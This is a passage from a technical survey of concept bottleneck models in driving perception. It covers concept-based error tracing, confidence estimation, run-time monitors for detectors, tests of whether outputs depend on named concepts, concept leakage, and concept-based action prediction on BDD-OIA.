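| Damaged part | Errors attributed to the encoder | Errors attributed to the head |
|---|---|---|
| encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| head | 101 | 4,571 |
| one block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method locates damage correctly more than nine times out of ten when the damage is spread through the encoder or confined to the head. When the damage is in a single block of the encoder, the method attributes 72% of the errors to the wrong part. The same test would suit a semantic bottleneck, and this result is a reason not to trust the distinction between "lost earlier" and "weighed badly" without running that test.

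Tracing errors to concepts is possible without a bottleneck. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection*, Dreyer, Samek and Lapuschkin (2023) identify the concepts a trained network used and locate them in the image. They point out that ordinary heat maps for segmentation usually resemble the predicted region.

### Confidence from the same 70 concepts

Losch and colleagues also used the concepts to estimate how far to trust each label. They trained one small classifier per class, which takes the 630 concept values $c_W$ in the window and outputs the probability that class $y$ is present:

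$$q_y = \sigma\!\left(w_y^{\top} c_W + b_y\right)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A second version adds a hidden layer of 350 units. If the network labels a pixel "person", its confidence is $q_{\text{person}}$. The researchers compared this confidence with the ordinary softmax margin.

The 76.3% of validation pixels with the highest confidence, as estimated from the concepts, reached an accuracy of 99%. The softmax margin, which needs no concepts or extra training, did slightly better.

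The figure of 99% needs some context, because this network already labels 94.7% of all pixels correctly. For every 1,000 pixels, the numbers work out roughly as follows:

| | Pixels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| accepted | 763 | 8 |
| rejected | 237 | 45 |
| total | 1,000 | 53 |

The rejected pixels include about 85% of the errors, but four in five rejected pixels are labelled correctly, so ignoring them all would discard a lot of correct information. The remaining errors make up 1% of the accepted pixels, or about 16,000 pixels in a full-size image, enough to cover 13 beacons of 20 by 60 pixels.

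The predictor probably wouldn't have flagged the beacon either. The researchers trained it only on samples that the network had labelled correctly, so its training data included no beacons that the network had misclassified as people. They describe it as an approximation of the network's decision boundary. Such an approximation tends to be confident where the network is, even when the network is wrong.

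The concepts don't improve the ranking, but they are useful for explaining a low score. The doorway's margin of 0.110 indicates low confidence. The concept values also show that evidence for legs is missing, which points to a different remedy than conflicting evidence would. This works best with the linear version, because an engineer could inspect its 630 weights per class. The version with a hidden layer has about 221,000 weights per class and is no easier to interpret than other small networks.

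The predictor might also help choose concepts. It ranked pixels better for classes with directly related concepts on the list than for classes without them, and Losch and colleagues suggest using such differences to revise the list. However, road, building and car have related concepts but are also large, common classes that would be easier to judge anyway, so the concepts may not fully explain the difference.

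A later method, from *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025), estimates confidence by checking whether concepts agree. A language model lists $K$ visual features for each class, such as "humps on back" for a camel. CLIP scores all features of all classes against the image, and the confidence is the share of the $K$ highest-scoring features that belong to the predicted class. For a predicted camel, the confidence is 0.9 if nine of the top ten features describe camels, and 0.5 if five describe camels and five describe horses. A refined version gives more weight to higher-ranked features.

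On ImageNet, with thresholds set to accept 95% of correct predictions, counting concepts also accepts 69.2% of the wrong ones, compared with 72.9% for the highest softmax probability over class names. The abstract reports this 3.7-point improvement. Averaging the same features for each class accepts 71.3%, so the counting itself gains only about 2 points. On CIFAR-10, some older scores separate right from wrong predictions slightly better overall. Counting conflicting concepts should help in cases like a person between cars. On the beacon, the concepts for a person are all wrong but mostly agree with each other.

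### Catching errors at run time

A run-time monitor checks a network's output while the car is driving and raises an alarm if the output looks unreliable. The three street errors are a useful test for these monitors because a different kind of check fails on each one.

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, check object detectors against the commonsense rule that a body part belongs to a person. Two of the three worked at Continental, a car-parts supplier. The three attached small concept models to inner layers of two already trained detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet. Unlike a bottleneck, these models leave the detector unchanged. Like the 2019 concept layer, each is a 1×1 convolution trained on labelled images, here for eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle.

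Fuzzy logic allows statements to be partly true. Let $a$ be the degree to which a pixel shows a body part and $b$ the degree to which the detector reports a person there. In one of the versions they tested, the truth of the rule and the strength of the alarm are

$$F = 1 - a + ab, \qquad M = 1 - F = a\,(1-b).$$

The alarm is strong where a body part is likely but the detector's person score is low. The monitor combines the scores of several parts as $a = 1 - \prod_j (1 - a_j)$. If "leg" and "arm" are both at 0.4 and the person score is 0.1, then $a$ is 0.64 and the alarm is 0.58. With yes-or-no logic and a threshold of 0.5, neither part would count and there would be no alarm. To get one value per image, the monitor averages the alarm over windows of 33 by 33 pixels, about the height of a head in these images, and takes the highest average.

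The researchers tested this on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The chance that a faulty image gets a higher alarm value than a sound one was up to 0.70 for EfficientDet and 0.63 for Mask R-CNN, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Fuzzy logic improved on yes-or-no logic by only 0.01 to 0.03, but it helped more when nobody had tuned the alarm threshold.

Schwalbe and colleagues also report that for EfficientDet the monitor can find at least 98% of the faulty images with at least 60% of its alarms justified. This is probably less impressive than it sounds, because EfficientDet must have had a larger share of faulty images than the 27.7% they give. At 27.7%, the result would imply a ranking score of at least 0.73, but they measured 0.70. If the share was near 60%, as EfficientDet's other scores suggest, raising an alarm on every image would have done about as well. The monitor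 is more convincing at a stricter setting, where it finds at least a tenth of the faulty images and at least 95% of its alarms are justified.

The monitor's concept models outline body parts poorly, which limits the monitor. For Mask R-CNN, their overlap with the labels was 0.26 for legs and 0.12 for wrists. The concept models were still good enough to help people find weaknesses in the detectors. In the images that broke the rule most, EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and Mask R-CNN confused people with animals and puppets. The researchers suggest adding partly hidden people to the training images, but didn't test this.

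On the street, the rule would probably catch the person between cars, since the evidence for a person is strong but the label is "car". It would miss the person in the doorway, because no body part is active there. It would also accept the beacon, where "foot" and "leg" agree with the label "person". The reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, would accept the beacon too. Schwalbe and colleagues used that reverse rule to look for detections of people who weren't there.

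The beacon example shows the need for a check by a second network that doesn't share the first one's features. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) uses a small concept bottleneck model for this. The model receives only the part of the image inside a detected box, predicts five parts of a person and five of a car, and classifies the object from them. If its class differs from the detector's, it raises an alarm. A filter first converts the image to edges that depend little on colour and lighting, which would remove the probable cause of the beacon's "skin" response. In artificial fog, the filter raised the model's accuracy in recognising people from 34.6% to 84.7%.

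As a monitor, it worked well only after further training. The table shows how it did at finding false detections of a detector on KITTI, a set of German street scenes:

| Object | Further training | Justified alarms | False detections found |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | no | 96% | 7% |
| car | yes | 81% | 56% |
| pedestrian | no | 83% | 1% |
| pedestrian | yes | 72% | 95% |

The further training used this detector's false detections, so the method is only partly independent of the detector and might need new training for a different one. The researchers split the KITTI images at random, so images from the same drive can end up in both halves, which would make the test easier.

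A monitor that inspects detected boxes can't find a pedestrian without a box. *TRIM* (2026), a monitor for detectors that use laser-scanner data, addresses missed objects, which it notes may leave no candidate detection and therefore no confidence score to check. It uses statistics of the detector's internal activations instead of named concepts, so it may reveal that something is unusual but not, for example, that a pedestrian's legs are missing.

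In dark or blurry scenes, the surroundings can warn of possible errors. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learn readable rules about the conditions in which a detector fails. For example, the rule for one typical case, a city street in clear weather and daytime with an image contrast of 0.67, predicts no error. They report that their approach improves safety more than other monitors do on their driving data, while keeping the system available. The rules describe conditions outside the network, and they stay readable when the network changes. But they apply to types of scene, so they would be little help when the network overlooks a clearly visible person in good light.

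Hu and colleagues also turned their concept comparisons into a monitor. For each image, it checks 324 statements such as "wheels are more present than ears" and compares the pattern with those of earlier correct and wrong predictions. They claim in the introduction that it detects about 80% of errors, but the total in their results is 16.3%, and the monitor wrongly flags 4.9% of correct predictions. The total can't be an average of the figures for individual classes, which range from 50% to 100%, so it must have been calculated differently. The test included only about 40 wrong predictions. If the total is right, the monitor would raise about nine false alarms for every error it catches, because correct predictions are much more common.

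All of these concept monitors assume that concept activations are reliable. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) questions this and treats unreliable concepts as a separate form of uncertainty. It tests reliability by connecting one model's concept detectors to another model's classifier that uses the same concepts. If the predictions get much worse, the activations carried information that only their original classifier could use. Training concepts and classes together makes this more likely. The 2019 network is partly protected because its concept layer was frozen before the later layers adapted to it. The monitor of Keser and colleagues is more exposed because it learned concepts and classes jointly and was then trained further on false detections. Their paper doesn't report whether "leg" and "arm" were still accurate afterwards.

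## Testing whether the output depends on the named concepts alone

The explanation of the beacon error assumes that the later layers use the "skin" channel as evidence of skin. Their only input is the 70 channels, but they could still mostly ignore the "skin" channel or use it as evidence of something else that also affects its value. AUiC and the error clusters can't rule out either possibility, because they don't involve changing a channel and observing the output.

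### Removing the evidence for one class

In 2019, Losch and colleagues chose a class, such as building, set every positive value in the related concept channels to 0 and ran the later layers again. If the network recognises buildings by their windows, doors and roofs, most building pixels should get a different label, and other pixels should keep theirs.

This is roughly what happened on a single street image. The network with the bottleneck after stage 4 relabelled the buildings as wall, and the one with the bottleneck after the pyramid relabelled them as sky. Few other pixels changed. The researchers then repeated the test for four classes on the whole validation set. The table shows the IoU of six classes in per cent.

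| Position | Concepts removed | Building | Wall | Car | Truck | Motorcycle | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | 91.4 | 51.4 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 63.2 | 74.1 |
| after stage 4 | building | 0.0 | 2.8 | 93.2 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 70.4 |
| after stage 4 | car | 90.4 | 33.4 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| after stage 4 | motorcycle | 91.2 | 47.6 | 93.5 | 80.1 | 8.9 | 72.0 |
| after stage 4 | bicycle | 91.1 | 49.3 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
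| after the pyramid | building | 25.5 | 36.8 | 92.5 | 70.1 | 58.5 | 72.6 |
| after the pyramid | car | 90.3 | 48.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 | 56.4 | 73.5 |
| after the pyramid | motorcycle | 90.8 | 50.3 | 93.2 | 70.9 | 22.4 | 73.0 |
| after the pyramid | bicycle | 90.9 | 49.2 | 93.1 | 71.2 | 32.8 | 39.1 |

In every row, the target class loses the most. Removing the building concepts hardly affects cars, and vice versa. The later layers therefore depend on the building channels to label buildings, and the losses aren't just general damage from unusual inputs. But the researchers didn't run the test for people or traffic signs, the two classes involved in the beacon error.

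### Why walls and trucks fall too

Some of the side effects are large. After stage 4, removing the building concepts also reduces wall from 51.4% to 2.8%, and removing the car concepts reduces truck from 81.1% to 5.6%.

One possible reason is that classes share parts. The Cityscapes class "wall" means a free-standing wall, but the concept list includes "wall" only as one of five building parts. Removing the building concepts therefore removes the only wall channel. Cars and trucks have separate channels for their wheels and windshields, but a "car wheel" channel that also responds to truck wheels would help the network recognise both. Losch and colleagues give a similar explanation for bicycles and motorcycles, which both have wheels and handlebars.

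The IoU for wall may also have fallen because building pixels that lose their label must get a different one, and those that become "wall" count as false positives for wall. Suppose the network labels 100 wall pixels correctly. At an IoU of 51.4%, the denominator is about 195. If about 3,400 building pixels also become "wall", the IoU drops to 2.8%, although the network still finds the same 100 wall pixels. This is plausible because buildings take up far more of a typical street image than free-standing walls, and building pixels did become "wall" in the single image. For trucks, about 1,700 relabelled car pixels per 100 correct truck pixels would be enough to explain the drop.

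Two other results in the table fit this explanation. Removing the car concepts after stage 4 lowers wall IoU by 18 points, although cars and walls share no parts. Removing the bicycle concepts reduces motorcycle IoU from 63.2% to 11.6%, but removing the motorcycle concepts lowers bicycle IoU by only 2.1 points. If bicycles cover many more pixels than motorcycles, bicycle pixels relabelled as motorcycle would far outnumber the true motorcycle pixels, while motorcycle pixels relabelled as bicycle would hardly affect bicycle IoU. Shared parts could also produce this difference if the network recognised motorcycles mainly by bicycle parts. Counting which labels replaced which would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports only IoU.

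### What remains after the pyramid

After the pyramid, building keeps an IoU of 25.5%, car 25.7% and bicycle 39.1%. (The row without removals probably describes a different network. After the pyramid, truck stays near 71% when unrelated concepts are removed, so its starting point there was probably about 71%, not 81.1%.)

Some of what remains may come from other concepts used as intended, such as recognising a building by its bricks. The test left the materials in place, so a façade could still provide evidence for brick, stone and glass, and a car for metal and rubber. The concept list also has separate entries for the doors, windows and wheels of vans and buses.

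The removal may also be incomplete. Concept training doesn't fix the channels' common level, so 0 doesn't mean "absent". If the "window" channel is usually around −4 where there is no window, lowering a value of 3 to 0 still leaves unusually strong evidence for a window. The test also leaves negative values unchanged, and the later layers can still distinguish −1 from −5.

Finally, other channels may carry information about buildings that is unrelated to the channels' names. The 0.0% after stage 4 shows that the network needs the building channels, but not that it uses only the information their names describe. If the "window" channel also reflected the height of a façade, the test would remove that information along with the evidence of windows. In the single image, the network labelled the façade "wall" even though the test had also removed all positive evidence from the "wall" channel.

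### Information beyond the name

Leakage, the information that a channel carries beyond its named concept, can be hard to notice. Suppose a "glass" channel outputs 2.1 on car windows and 2.4 on shop windows. Both values correctly indicate glass, so an engineer would read them the same way, but the later layers can use the difference to tell a car from a building.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, express the absence of leakage as a condition on the channel's value $Z_j$, the true concept $C_j$ and the image $X$:

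$$I(Z_j;\,X \mid C_j) = 0$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The condition requires that the channel's exact value reveal nothing about the image beyond whether the concept is present, and the "glass" channel does not meet it.

Driving models have the same problem when they name the wrong concepts but still choose the right action. Researchers have adapted the removal test to planners by suppressing individual features.

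The two kinds of semantic bottleneck leave very different amounts of room for leakage. A USB with 50 channels makes one choice among 50 at each location, which can carry at most

$$\log_2 50 \approx 5.6 \text{ bits.}$$

When this USB was placed after the pyramid in PSPNet, only 40 channels were ever active, which lowers the limit to 5.3 bits. Losch and colleagues still found almost no loss of accuracy, so the task needs very little information per location.

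An SSB outputs 70 real numbers with no such limit. If it indicated only the most likely part and material, it could output 59 × 11 = 649 combinations, or about 9.3 bits. But if the later layers could distinguish just eight levels in each channel, the 70 channels could carry 210 bits. Almost all of this capacity would represent differences that the concept names don't describe.

A low limit restricts leakage but doesn't make the names correct. A USB channel named "road" might also be active on smooth pavement. The later layers also take input from several locations at once, so the arrangement of active channels can convey information that no single channel has. Nine choices in a 3 by 3 window can carry up to 51 bits.

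### Concepts that have nothing to do with streets

Losch and colleagues report two results that could be signs of leakage, although they don't present them that way. For the first, they placed the bottleneck after the pyramid and compared hand-picked street concepts with random draws from the remaining Broden+ concepts. They measured pixel accuracy at five set sizes, from 6 to 86 concepts. The street concepts did better in small sets, especially below 60 concepts, but the difference was negligible at 86.

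If a network can segment a street equally well through unrelated concepts, the names can't be what makes the layer useful. Linear algebra shows how this could happen. The concept layer computes $Wx$ from the 4,096 features $x$, and any weighted sum of its outputs is also a weighted sum of the original features:

$$V(Wx) = (VW)\,x$$

The names of the rows of $W$ don't matter here, and 86 mixtures of the features may be enough to distinguish 19 classes. Losch and colleagues similarly suggest that the set of concepts becomes "over complete" at this size.

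There are also less worrying explanations. The random concepts may be less irrelevant than they sound, since a channel trained on the legs of animals may respond to the legs of people, and one trained on cupboard doors may respond to front doors. Pixel accuracy could also hide a real difference. It stayed high when the hand-picked list shrank to 36 concepts, although the mIoU fell sharply. Irrelevant concepts could likewise make the network worse at segmenting poles or signs with little effect on pixel accuracy. It would help to measure the mIoU of both sets and to test 86 random mixtures of the features that were never trained on any concept.

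### What a softmax takes away

In 2021 Losch and colleagues trained the PSPNet with an SSB after the pyramid, both with and without a softmax on the concept values that the SSB passes on. The mIoU was 74.7% without the softmax and 43.0% with it.

A softmax keeps the order of the concepts at each location, so the later layers should lose little if they relied mainly on which concepts were strongest. The loss of 31.7 points suggests that they also used finer differences. Suppose one part's value is 5 below that of the strongest part and another's is 8 below. A softmax reduces them to at most 0.7% and 0.03%, which makes the difference between them hard to use. Concept training treats both parts as absent, so whatever the later layers learned from that difference was probably leakage.

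But a softmax also removes legitimate information. Suppose three part channels output 4, 3 and 2 on a car door, and −4, −5 and −6 on plain road, where none of the parts is present. The softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9% in both cases, so the later layers can't use the low raw values to recognize that the road has none of these parts. Much of a street image shows road, sky or vegetation, for which the list has few parts or none, so this could explain a large share of the loss.

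The softmax may also have made training harder, because most of the inputs to the later layers become tiny. It lowered the layer's AUiC too, so the networks with and without it differ in more than leakage. The USB shows that a softmax doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but the meanings of its channels were learned in training rather than set in advance. At most, the comparison shows that this network needs more than the relative strength of its 70 named concepts.

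### The layers after the bottleneck

Even if the "skin" channel were leak-free, it would still be unclear how the network gets from "skin" to "person". Marcos et al. consider this hard to study because the decoder is non-linear. The removal test covers only one kind of change. It shows that buildings disappear when all their positive evidence is removed, but not how much a window counts, or whether it counts less when the surrounding area is metal.

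The two problems make each other worse. A non-linear decoder can use small differences, such as that between 2.1 and 2.4 in the "glass" channel, in ways that a table of weights would not show. This is a greater concern when the bottleneck is placed after stage 4, because more layers follow it there than after the pyramid. Moving the bottleneck later makes the decoder easier to study but doesn't remove the extra information from the channels.

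### Evidence from other concept bottlenecks

Nobody appears to have directly measured leakage in a semantic bottleneck for street segmentation. The evidence comes mostly from CBMs that classify whole images. Two workshop papers raised the problem in 2021. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al.) tested whether concept values also reveal concepts that were left out of training. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al.) used heat maps on bird photographs and found that the models often didn't predict a concept from the part of the image where it appears.

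Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the bird labels were part of the problem. In that dataset, all birds of a species share one list of attributes, even if a photograph cuts off the tail. The researchers instead generated images of three playing cards, with one concept for each of the 52 cards and the poker hand as the label to predict. When the cards appeared in varied combinations, typically 70% to 80% of the positive heat-map relevance for a concept fell on the correct card. When the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, the model could not learn which card belonged to which concept, and the heat maps no longer matched the correct cards.

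This result is encouraging for an SSB, because people outlined its concepts pixel by pixel. But some concepts still occur together at the same pixels. Rubber in a street scene is mostly on wheels, so a "rubber" channel could detect wheels instead and make few mistakes. A channel can also leak information while using the right region. The "glass" channel in the earlier example uses only glass regions but still distinguishes cars from shops.

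Almudévar and colleagues make a more general argument. CBM training rewards a channel for containing all the information about its concept, but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the extreme case, a channel could encode the whole image and still satisfy the training objective. They tested this by leaving some properties of an image out of the concepts and checking whether the concept values revealed them anyway. For a left-out property $N$, the concepts $C$ and the channel values $Z$, their measure is

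$$\text{URR} = \frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)}{H(N)}$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty reduction ratio (URR) is the share of the uncertainty about $N$ that disappears when a classifier is given the channel values in addition to the true concepts. A leak-free layer would have a URR of 0.

One test used Shapes3D, a set of generated images. The task was to name an object's shape from concepts such as its colour and size. The CBM's channels removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colours, which were not among the concepts, and 20.6% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. An ordinary network without concepts removed 45.5% and 42.7%, respectively.

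The orientation result matters for the SSB because its concept layer can leak information even though it is frozen. Freezing stops the segmentation task from pushing extra information into the layer, but the channels can still contain information they weren't trained to keep, and the later layers can learn to use it.

Leakage can also make interventions unreliable. To correct a concept in an ordinary CBM, one usually sets the channel to its 5th percentile for "absent" or its 95th percentile for "present", which overwrites everything else the channel carried. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts this way could increase the error. On a dataset of animals, where all the models had little leakage, the different model types responded almost identically to corrections. If an engineer lowered "skin" at the beacon and the label changed, the reason might be the skin evidence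 or something else that the channel carried.

### Random strings as concepts

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) tested models that classify everyday photographs using irrelevant concepts, either terms from Roman law or 2,500 random strings of letters. With the usual linear concept layer, the models classified 100 kinds of object with over 85% accuracy using either set. An explanation from such a model might therefore cite an object's resemblance to a meaningless string, such as "hboxpfschan", as the reason for its classification.

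They call this the linearity problem. If a linear concept layer $W_c$ precedes a linear classifier $W_f$, the model computes $W_f W_c f(x)$ from the image features $f(x)$, and the two matrices can be multiplied into one. Their network has 2,048 features, so 2,500 concepts can in principle preserve everything a linear classifier could use. The same algebra applies to the street experiment, but the problem is less severe there because 86 concepts can't preserve all 4,096 features. Placing the 70 named concepts after the pyramid also reduced accuracy somewhat, which shows that they restrict the network at least to some degree.

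Their solution is to put a non-linear step inside the concept layer. With this step, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points. The model with relevant concepts reached 85.5%, so the one with random strings must still have reached about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. The model therefore kept most of its accuracy with meaningless names. These results suggest a weaker conclusion than Tapli and colleagues' claim that the non-linear step forces predictions to pass through the concepts.

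At least the first half of the SSB has the structure they warn against, because its concept layer is linear and the non-linear steps come afterwards. Those steps prevent the two halves from collapsing into one matrix, but they don't stop the later layers from extracting unnamed information and may even help them do so.

Tapli and colleagues also propose checking a concept list before training. They score how well each concept fits an image, convert the 100 highest scores into percentages and calculate their entropy. A lower value means a few concepts stand out. For the everyday photographs, the average entropy was 3.66 with relevant concepts and 4.57 with random strings, close to the maximum of 4.61. For birds, the difference was much smaller, with averages of 4.31 for attributes chosen by people and 4.49 for concepts from Roman law. This check could help find unsuitable concepts for street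 scenes, but it can't detect leakage through suitable ones.

### Yes-or-no concepts

The most direct remedy is to pass on only whether each concept is present. The values 2.1 and 2.4 for glass would then both become 1. The table compares accuracy and leakage in the tests by Almudévar and colleagues. The yes-or-no model also accounts for which concepts tend to occur together. The last two columns are for a model with a strong penalty on leakage. All values are percentages, and leakage is the average URR for left-out properties relevant to the task.

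| Task | Ordinary CBM: accuracy | Ordinary CBM: leakage | Yes-or-no concepts: accuracy | Strong penalty: accuracy | Strong penalty: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shapes (MPI3D) | 99.9 | 28.1 | 24.2 | 24.9 | 0.0 |
| shapes (Shapes3D) | 100.0 | 18.1 | 29.7 | 30.1 | 0.0 |
| everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 73.8 | 18.5 | 68.9 | 70.5 | 17.6 |
| bird species (CUB) | 77.6 | 3.8 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 2.4 |
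| animals (AwA2) | 91.1 | 1.4 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 0.7 |

The loss of accuracy depends mainly on whether the concepts are sufficient for the task. An object's colour and size reveal little about its shape, so the ordinary CBM could only have reached almost 100% by passing information about shape through channels named after other concepts. On birds and animals, where the concepts describe the classes well, yes-or-no concepts reduce accuracy by only 1 to 2 points.

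Street scenes probably lie in between. The 70 concepts describe cars and people in detail but include no part of a traffic sign. A yes-or-no SSB could transmit only the strongest part and the strongest material at each location. Losch and colleagues tested the softmax but don't report results for this stricter version.

Yes-or-no values can also leak information through consistent mistakes. If the "bus mirror" channel is wrongly active on most traffic signs, the later layers will learn to use it to detect traffic signs. Koh and colleagues' independent training avoids this because the later part of the model learns only from true concept labels. On bird photographs, this was about as accurate as learning from the raw outputs of a finished concept layer. On X-rays, learning from the raw outputs reduced the error slightly, from 0.435 to 0.418.

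A street segmenter can't be trained this way for now, because the Cityscapes training images have no concept labels.

### Penalising extra information

Almudévar and colleagues instead keep real-valued channels but penalise leakage during training. For concepts that are either present or absent, and up to constant factors, they minimise

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta \sum_j L_{\text{concept},j} + \gamma \sum_j (z_j - 3s_j)^2$$

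where $s_j$ is 1 if concept $j$ is present and −1 if it isn't. The last term pulls all values for "present" towards 3 and all values for "absent" towards −3. The 2.1 for car windows and the 2.4 for shop windows would both move towards 3. Training also adds random noise to the channels, which makes small remaining differences hard to use. A larger $\gamma$ makes the penalty stronger.

On Shapes3D, a weak penalty reduced measured leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. Since the concepts alone support only about 30% accuracy, the channels must still have carried the object's shape. The URR in this test covers only the floor and wall colours, so a low URR doesn't prove that a model has stopped leaking the answer.

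The penalty was also much less effective on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest version reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6% and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. The researchers acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult for highly varied images, which suggests it would be difficult for street scenes too.

An SSB could use the penalty while its concept layer trains on Broden+, which has the concept labels. But a linear layer on frozen features has limited ability to give all glass the same value, and nothing would enforce this on Cityscapes images, which look different. Unfreezing the earlier layers would allow more adjustment during training but could harm the features needed for segmentation.

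### Simpler final layers

A linear final layer would answer the objection about the decoder, but PSPNet became much less accurate when the bottleneck was placed just before such a layer. A linear layer also makes each concept contribute to the output independently of the others.

Marcos et al. propose a middle way. Their model first combines concepts into small groups and then adds up the contributions of the groups. The activation of group $i$ is

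$$z_i = \prod_j a_j^{G_{ij}}$$

where $a_j$ is the probability of concept $j$, between 0 and 1, and the weights $G_{ij}$ of each group add up to 1. The product works like a soft "and", since one missing member is enough to suppress the group. Suppose "skin" and "torso" have equal weight. On a pedestrian with 0.9 for skin and 0.8 for torso, the group has an activation of 0.85. On an object with 0.9 for skin but 0.05 for torso, it has only 0.21, whereas a plain average would give 0.48.

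This wouldn't necessarily have prevented the beacon error, because "foot" and "leg" were also high there. A group of "skin" and "leg" would have been active as well. But the engineer could have seen which group produced the label and checked whether it was sensible.

The researchers tested the model on landscape photographs, using 102 attributes to predict how scenic people found them. It was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network on held-out images from the same collection, and about equally accurate on a separate set of Flickr photographs. The task requires one score per image, which is much easier to explain than a segmentation into 19 classes.

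Even when the groups are readable, the concept values can carry information that their names don't describe. Marcos et al. finish training by adjusting the whole network for both the attributes and the scenic score, so the attribute values may come to carry extra information about the score. Tapli and colleagues show that a linear final layer, though easy to read, can make the concept names irrelevant if the concept layer is also linear. Their non-linear concept layer reduces that risk, but accuracy on the 100 kinds of object fell to 82.3%, compared with 91.3% for a classifier without concepts. Training the model to imitate that classifier raised its accuracy to 85.5%. They warn that this imitation may bring leakage back, because the model could learn to reproduce information about the labels that its concepts don't describe.

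## Concepts between the road scene and the driving action

A car has to decide whether to brake, steer or keep going, and a class for every pixel is not enough for that. Some researchers have therefore placed the named concepts just before the decision. These concepts describe the situation rather than the parts and materials at one location, such as "traffic light is red", "obstacle: car" and "solid line on the left". The network then outputs an action such as "stop" or a control value such as a steering angle.

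In the notation of Koh and colleagues, such a model still computes $x \to c \to y$, but $c$ is one list of concepts for the whole image. This suits the driving decision, since a red light means "stop" wherever it appears in the image, but the list doesn't record where each concept is. The concepts also involve more judgement than "wheel" or "glass", since a parked car, for example, is an obstacle only if it blocks the way.

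### Four actions and 21 reasons

Much of this work uses the BDD-OIA dataset. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset, which is built from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. The researchers selected 22,924 five-second clips of busy scenes, with at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles, in varied weather and at different times of day. Crowd workers marked which of four actions were possible (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and which of 21 reasons applied. Lane changes count as turns because real turns were too rare. The researchers used only the last frame of each clip, with 16,082 frames for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing.

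Several driving actions can be correct for the same road image. A car behind a stopped bus, for example, may have to brake but be free to change lanes. Labels taken from motion sensors record only what the driver did, and just 205 of the 11,236 training images labeled this way showed a turn. A model trained on them would learn that turning is almost never possible.

The usual score is F1, which ignores the many correct "no" answers:

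$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

A model that never reports a reason present in 1% of images is 99% accurate on that reason, but its F1 score is 0. The papers report two versions of F1. Mean F1 averages over the classes, so a rare reason counts as much as a common one, while overall F1 averages over all predictions.

Xu and colleagues' own network predicts actions and reasons side by side from the same features. It has no bottleneck, so correcting a predicted reason by hand would leave the action unchanged. Its loss is the action error plus $\lambda$ times the reason error. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 raised the overall F1 for actions from 0.675 to 0.734 and the F1 for left turns from 0.419 to 0.630, so learning the reasons helped the network choose actions. The F1 for the reasons was only 0.422 overall and 0.208 when averaged over the 21 reasons.

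Some of the errors are in the labels. In *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Hu, Jing and colleagues show a frame labelled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. They used the vision-language model GPT-4V to write richer descriptions of the scenes, but did not let it choose the action because its answers were unreliable. In *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024), removing duplicates and images with missing annotations left 11,300 images, about half of the original set. Some of the published counts also look wrong. A rider is listed as the obstacle in 5,255 images and a car in only 233, which is hard to believe of streets full of cars, and someone may have swapped the rows.

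### Nine channels without names

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, made the actions depend on the reasons. Both worked at Aisin, a car-parts maker. They expected 21 concepts to be too few for good decisions, and argued that people also act on know-how they can't put into words. Their model therefore adds nine channels without labels. It works as follows:

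1. A frozen object detector, Faster R-CNN, extracts features from the image, and a small trained module condenses them into a list $h$ of 2,048 numbers.
2. One layer turns $h$ into 30 concept values $c_j$, of which 21 have names. Of the nine unnamed values, the seven largest stay and the other two become 0.
3. A separate network of three layers turns $h$ into a weight $\theta_j$ for each concept.
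4. The score of an action is the weighted sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{30} \theta_j(x)\, c_j(x).$$

An engineer can read off how much each concept contributed to "stop" in a particular image. The weights can differ from one image to the next, unlike those in an ordinary linear layer.

The training loss has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{21} L_{\text{concept},j} + \alpha L_{\text{dis}} + \beta L_{\theta}$$

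The first two terms are the same as in an ordinary CBM. For $L_{\text{dis}}$, a small discriminator network receives the concept values of one image and the features $h$ of either the same image or another one. It learns to output 1 if both come from the same image and 0 otherwise, which is possible only if the concept values contain information that identifies the image. In an earlier design, a second network had to reconstruct the whole image from the concepts, which took too much computation for large images.

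The last term keeps the weights steady. By the product rule, the gradient of the score with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_h f = J_c^{\top}\theta + J_\theta^{\top} c,$$

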